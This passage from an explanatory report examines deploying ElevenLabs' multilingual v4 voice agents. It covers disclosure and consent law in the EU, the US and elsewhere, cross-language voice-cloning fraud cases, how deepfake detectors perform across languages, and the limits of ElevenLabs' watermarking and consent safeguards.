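That employee also has to speak Yoruba. If nobody is available at night, the agent can offer a callback in the morning. Live interpretation is another option, but it may fail for the same customers the agent failed, especially if their accent or a bad line caused the trouble.

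If the results are good, the supplier can send 5% of Yoruba callers to the agent for a few weeks and count how many call again within seven days about the same problem. The supplier should repeat the main tests whenever it changes a model. It should also test the backup speech model, because ElevenLabs' older models don't support Yoruba, and the problem could otherwise go unnoticed until a call during an outage.

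Automating calls may not be worth it for a language with few callers. Suppose a company gets 200 four-minute calls a month in Maltese. Eleven Realtime would cost about $64 a month before language-model fees. If testing takes 80 hours of native speakers' time at $25 an hour, it costs $2,000, or about as much as two and a half years of those monthly charges. The calls total only about 13 hours a month, so one Maltese-speaking employee could answer them alongside other work.

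## What legal duties and fraud risks come with agents in many languages?

A company that uses a voice agent in the European Union must make sure callers know they are talking to an AI. In the United States, it generally needs people's consent before calling them with an AI voice. Some places also give customers a right to service in a particular language. Most of these rules are the same whatever language the agent speaks, but they are harder to follow when nobody in the company's legal department understands that language.

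Fraud is the other concern, because an impostor can also make one voice speak many languages. Software that detects synthetic speech often fails on languages and speech models missing from its training data.

### Telling callers in Europe

The main European rules for voice agents are in Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that talk to people must make sure those people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, this duty applies even to low-risk systems. ElevenLabs designed v4 to sound human, so a company using it shouldn't rely on the exception.

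The Act also treats a company as a provider if it has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name, so an electricity supplier that builds an agent with ElevenLabs' tools and presents it as its own assistant could well count as one. The agent can comply by introducing itself as an AI in its first sentence. Article 50 doesn't specify a language for this notice, but the notice has to be clear. If a caller hears it in English and then switches to Yoruba, the agent should repeat it in Yoruba.

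For audio, providers must also mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form, and deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must disclose deepfakes (Kovalchuk, *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, 2026). A clone of a well-known presenter's voice could be a deepfake if callers would take it for the presenter, but an invented voice normally wouldn't be.

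The EU delayed the marking duty for existing systems just before it was due to start. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. It gave systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported from Poland that day that the duty now applied. Sidley, another law firm, notes that the delay covered only marking. ElevenLabs released v4 on 28 September, so v4 probably had to comply from its first day. The company might have argued that v4 was an update to an older system and so qualified for the delay, but the delay ended on 2 December.

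Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers providers and deployers voluntary guidance on how to comply.

ElevenLabs' speech recognition can detect emotion, and Article 50 requires deployers to tell people when a system infers their emotions from biometric data, which may include the sound of a voice. The Act also lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The stricter rules for high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). A supplier that doesn't need emotion detection could turn it off to avoid these rules.

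China and South Korea have similar rules. Since September 2025, China has required an audible cue in synthetic audio as well as a hidden label in the file, so an inaudible watermark alone isn't enough there. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI.

### Phoning people in the United States

In January 2024, calls with a fake Joe Biden voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) then ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, as Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans* recounts.

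Under that law, a company generally needs a person's consent before it calls her with an artificial voice, and marketing calls have stricter consent rules. She can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the company knowingly broke the law. Ten thousand unlawful calls could cost the company at least $5 million in damages, compared with about $4,100 to make them with Eleven Realtime Max.

The rule covers only calls that a company makes, so it applies when an agent phones customers about late payments but not when a customer phones about her bill. If a customer asks for a callback, the supplier should keep a record of her request. It should also ask for consent in a language she understands, since consent to a form she couldn't read would be hard to defend in court.

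### The right to service in a language

Quebec's language law gives consumers the right to service in French, and consumers in Catalonia can choose between Catalan and Spanish. v4 speaks all three languages, so an agent could in principle satisfy both laws, but the rest of the service has to be available in the customer's language too. If the agent can change a tariff in Spanish but not in Catalan, or can transfer callers only to employees who speak Spanish, the company isn't really offering service in Catalan.

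The Basque Country also has language rules for companies that deal with consumers. Basque isn't among v4's listed languages, so a company there would need a different speech model or human staff. In December 2025, Spain adopted a national customer service law that lets customers of energy suppliers and other large companies ask for a person, so these companies can't rely on agents alone.

Rules that require human review are harder to follow with a live agent. A 2024 US health rule, issued under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator check machine translations of critical texts. A translator can check a fixed script about preparing for surgery, but not an answer that the agent composes during the call.

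A hospital could limit the agent to approved scripts for anything critical and transfer other medical questions to a qualified interpreter. Arguing that an agent writing directly in Spanish isn't translating would be a risky defence, because a wrong dose is just as dangerous whether or not the sentence began in English.

### One call from Ibadan

Suppose the electricity supplier runs its agent from Kraków, and a customer in Ibadan calls to ask about her bill in Yoruba. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers the call because the company is in the EU, even though she isn't. Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 also covers it because she is in Nigeria. The US calling rules don't apply.

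| Question | Main rules | What the supplier should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must the agent say it is an AI? | EU AI Act, though its reach is less clear when the caller is outside the EU | Say so in Yoruba at the start |
| May the supplier record her? | GDPR and the Nigerian Act, which both require a legal basis and clear information | Explain the purpose before recording starts |
| May it store the audio abroad? | Both laws, which restrict transfers to other countries | Check the location and contract of every company that receives the audio |
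| May the agent decide to cut off her power? | Both laws, which limit important decisions made only by software | Have an employee decide |

The GDPR allows call recording on legal bases other than consent, but some jurisdictions are stricter. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation is a crime, and California generally requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to being recorded. A supplier that wants one procedure for all its markets should ask every caller for permission and continue the call unrecorded if the caller refuses.

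Storage is more complicated, because the audio or transcript may pass through a phone company, a speech recogniser and a language model in three countries. The GDPR allows data to leave the European Economic Area if the European Commission decides that the destination protects data adequately, or if the companies sign suitable contracts. Nigeria has a broadly similar system. Neither law bans foreign storage outright, though particular industries may have stricter rules.

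The supplier's legal risk also depends on its ElevenLabs plan. According to BAA Atlas' *Does ElevenLabs train on your data?*, the company may by default use voice data from its cheaper plans to improve its models. Customers can opt out, but only for data they provide afterwards. Enterprise customers can choose a mode that deletes most data as soon as the model has processed it. This reduces the risk, but the supplier must then keep its own transcripts to find out why the agent misread a bill.

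### A stolen voice in another language

Cross-language cloning lets an impostor use someone's voice in a language that person has never spoken. This probably works least well on close relatives, who would be suspicious if the person suddenly spoke a new language. Employees who have heard a foreign director only in videos may be easier to deceive because they may not know which languages he speaks.

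The clearest example of listeners being misled comes from official calls rather than fraud. In 2023, New York's mayor, Eric Adams, sent residents recorded calls in his cloned voice in languages including Mandarin and Yiddish, neither of which he speaks. He said people had stopped him in the street because they thought he spoke Mandarin. Employees could make the same mistake about a director they have never met.

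Criminals have used fake voices in languages other than English, though in the well-known cases the impersonated person spoke the language used. In February 2025, callers apparently using a clone of the Italian defence minister's voice asked wealthy Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million before police froze the funds. In northern China in 2023, a man sent 4.3 million yuan, about $600,000, after a video call with a fake version of his friend.

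There seem to be no good statistics on such fraud by language. *XMAD-Bench* (Ciobanu, Hiji and colleagues, 2025) cites a tenfold rise in deepfake fraud from 2022 to 2023, but the figure covers deepfakes of every kind and comes from Sumsub, which sells identity checks.

Better speech models may increase the risk of fraud more for speakers of smaller languages than for speakers of English. A foreign gang trying to deceive people in Malta once had to find a Maltese speaker or use English. A model that speaks Maltese with a native accent removes that obstacle, and people who have rarely heard synthetic Maltese may be less suspicious of it.

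US law protects victims unevenly because rights over a person's voice vary by state. The proposed NO FAKES Act would create a federal right. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked a quick vote in September over free speech concerns, according to the software consultancy Fora Soft.

### Detectors in unfamiliar languages

Most detectors are neural networks that score each recording and reject it as synthetic if the score falls below a threshold. *When Spoof Detectors Travel* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 public detectors on speech from 24 open TTS systems in 66 languages. The table shows the share of synthetic clips that four of the detectors caught. Odia and Uzbek are among the languages added in v4.

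| Language | AASIST3 | DF Arena 1B | SSL-AASIST | Nes2Net |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 93.3% | 87.1% | 10.6% | 5.8% |
| Polish | 83.9% | 43.4% | 27.1% | 8.0% |
| Swahili | 99.6% | 70.1% | 9.7% | 2.5% |
| Odia | 100% | 65.9% | 68.1% | 40.9% |
| Uzbek | 96.5% | 58.4% | 62.0% | 78.8% |
| Welsh | 0.2% | 29.5% | 91.7% | 97.3% |

Some of the variation arises because the mix of TTS systems differed between languages. But large gaps remained when Borodin and colleagues compared languages using the same detector and TTS system. AASIST3's results on speech from Piper differed by 99.5 percentage points between Danish and Welsh.

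AASIST3 might reject two out of five genuine callers if a bank used it at the threshold tested, even though its average of 90% across all the languages makes it look like the best of the 11 detectors. Each detector's threshold was set on existing test sets, at the point where its error rates on real and synthetic speech were equal. For AASIST3, that rate was 41%.

Ten of the 11 detectors did slightly better in low-resource languages than in all languages together, although Borodin and colleagues write that several did noticeably worse. The most likely reason for the better results is that older, more artificial-sounding systems produced much of the speech in those languages. That would make the results a poor guide to how easily a detector could detect Yoruba speech generated by v4.

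Ciobanu and colleagues tested detectors on speech from generators that weren't used in training. They trained the detectors separately in seven languages. On new clips from generators used in training, the two detectors below were right at least 99.7% of the time. The table shows their accuracy on unfamiliar generators. Half of the clips were real, so guessing would score 50%.

| Language | Detector built on wav2vec 2.0 | Detector built on Whisper |
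| --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| English | 69.7% | 90.9% |
| German | 94.9% | 72.8% |
| Mandarin | 71.0% | 76.7% |
| Romanian | 78.1% | 75.7% |
| Russian | 61.8% | 93.9% |
| Spanish | 94.6% | 71.1% |

Neither detector was better in every case. The harder test also used different speakers and sources of real speech, so the new generators may not explain the whole drop.

The Romanian result shows that part of the problem is where the threshold is set. The Whisper-based detector misjudged 24% of the Romanian clips, but would have misjudged only about 2% with the best threshold. To find that threshold, a company needs clips it already knows are real or fake, and it is unlikely to have any from a fraudster's newest model.

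In this study, a new language alone did little to reduce the wav2vec detector's accuracy. After training on five languages, it was 99.97% accurate in English and Mandarin, which weren't among them, when the speech came from generators included in its training. With unfamiliar generators, its accuracy fell to 89%. Training on several languages probably helped, but many public detectors have been trained mostly on English and a few other widely spoken languages.

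*MLAAD* (2024) is a collection of synthetic speech in 54 languages, made with 205 TTS models, that developers can use for such training. Detectors trained on it did best on four of eight test sets, while those trained on ASVspoof 2019, an older English collection, did best on the rest. MLAAD contains only synthetic speech, so developers have to add real recordings. Ciobanu and colleagues warn that if some languages appear only in fake recordings, a detector may learn to treat the language itself as a sign of fraud. Such a detector could reject a genuine caller because she speaks Yoruba, for example.

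Work on this problem continues, mostly in European languages. *Segmented vs. Contextual Phoneme Encoding for Cross-Language Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests detection in five languages, including Polish and Ukrainian, after training on German, English and Spanish. The method uses pronunciation dictionaries to locate each speech sound, and the researchers had to exclude more than a third of their recordings. They would probably have to exclude even more in a language such as Kamba, which has fewer such resources.

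None of these studies tested v4.

### ElevenLabs' safeguards

According to ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company tries to prevent misuse by vetting customers at sign-up, blocking clones of celebrities and other high-risk voices, and monitoring the platform with software and human reviewers. It bans serious offenders and reports crimes to the police, but acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes miss misuse. After the fake Biden calls, it banned the account behind the recording, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024).

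Blocking famous voices does little to protect the finance director of a mid-sized Polish company, who depends on consent checks that vary with the type of clone. Customers can make professional clones only of their own voices. They need about 30 minutes of recordings and must read a text aloud so that ElevenLabs can compare the voices. An instant clone is easier to make from a stolen recording, but Fora Soft reports that customers only have to confirm that they have the right to use the voice.

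ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, criticizes ElevenLabs for making users solely responsible for other people's consent. Consumer Reports made a similar criticism in 2025, when it found that ElevenLabs and three of the five other voice cloning services it examined had no technical way to confirm a speaker's consent.

ElevenLabs' main answer to fraud is that it can hold people accountable afterwards. Fletcher writes in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the company can trace audio back to the user who made it. That may deter some people and help the police, but it doesn't return victims' money. The critics seem right that instant clones need a stronger check.

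A spoken statement of consent would help. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* recommends a new sentence recorded live through the microphone, but warns that someone could still generate it with another TTS system. Making the check work in all 95 supported languages also wouldn't be trivial, since ElevenLabs' existing read-aloud check had trouble with one of Serbian's two alphabets.

ElevenLabs also offers a free detector for its own audio. It probably works on v4 recordings, but only by finding a watermark, an inaudible pattern that the company began adding to its audio in June 2026 with Google DeepMind's SynthID. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* says the company would extend the watermark from free users to all customers and audio products during July, two months before v4 came out. ElevenLabs doesn't seem to have confirmed that it did so, or that every v4 recording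 has a watermark.

The watermark is part of the sound, so it should work about equally well in English and Yoruba. Fletcher reports that it survives compression, trimming and speed changes, but gives no detection rates, overall or by language. Many phone lines cut high frequencies, which might weaken the watermark.

If the detector finds no watermark, it uses an older classifier that looks for typical features of ElevenLabs speech. ElevenLabs says this classifier works only with its older models. An earlier version of ElevenLabs' *AI Speech Classifier* page warned that the classifier was unreliable for v3, so it's probably unreliable for v4 too.

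ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* page gives the classifier 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified audio. In other words, it finds 80% of ElevenLabs clips, and 99% of the clips it flags really are from ElevenLabs. But precision depends on how common those clips are. If half of the test clips came from ElevenLabs, the classifier must have wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the others. If only one clip in 1,000 came from ElevenLabs, the precision would be

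(0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.008) ≈ 9%

About ten out of eleven warnings would then be false, which would make the classifier a poor way to screen ordinary phone calls.

People can't easily check a suspicious call while it is happening, because they have to record it, sign in and upload the file. On 17 November ElevenLabs released a test version of an interface that lets other software check for watermarks, according to Releasebot's *Eleven Labs Release Notes*. A bank could perhaps build this into its phone system. But the detector can't read other companies' watermarks, and a fraudster can choose an open model that adds none, so a negative result doesn't mean the caller is human.

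The electricity supplier's safest policy is never to accept a voice as proof of identity. An employee who gets an urgent payment request in the director's voice should hang up and call the director on a known number. Customers should confirm who they are with a code or through the supplier's app, whatever language they speak.
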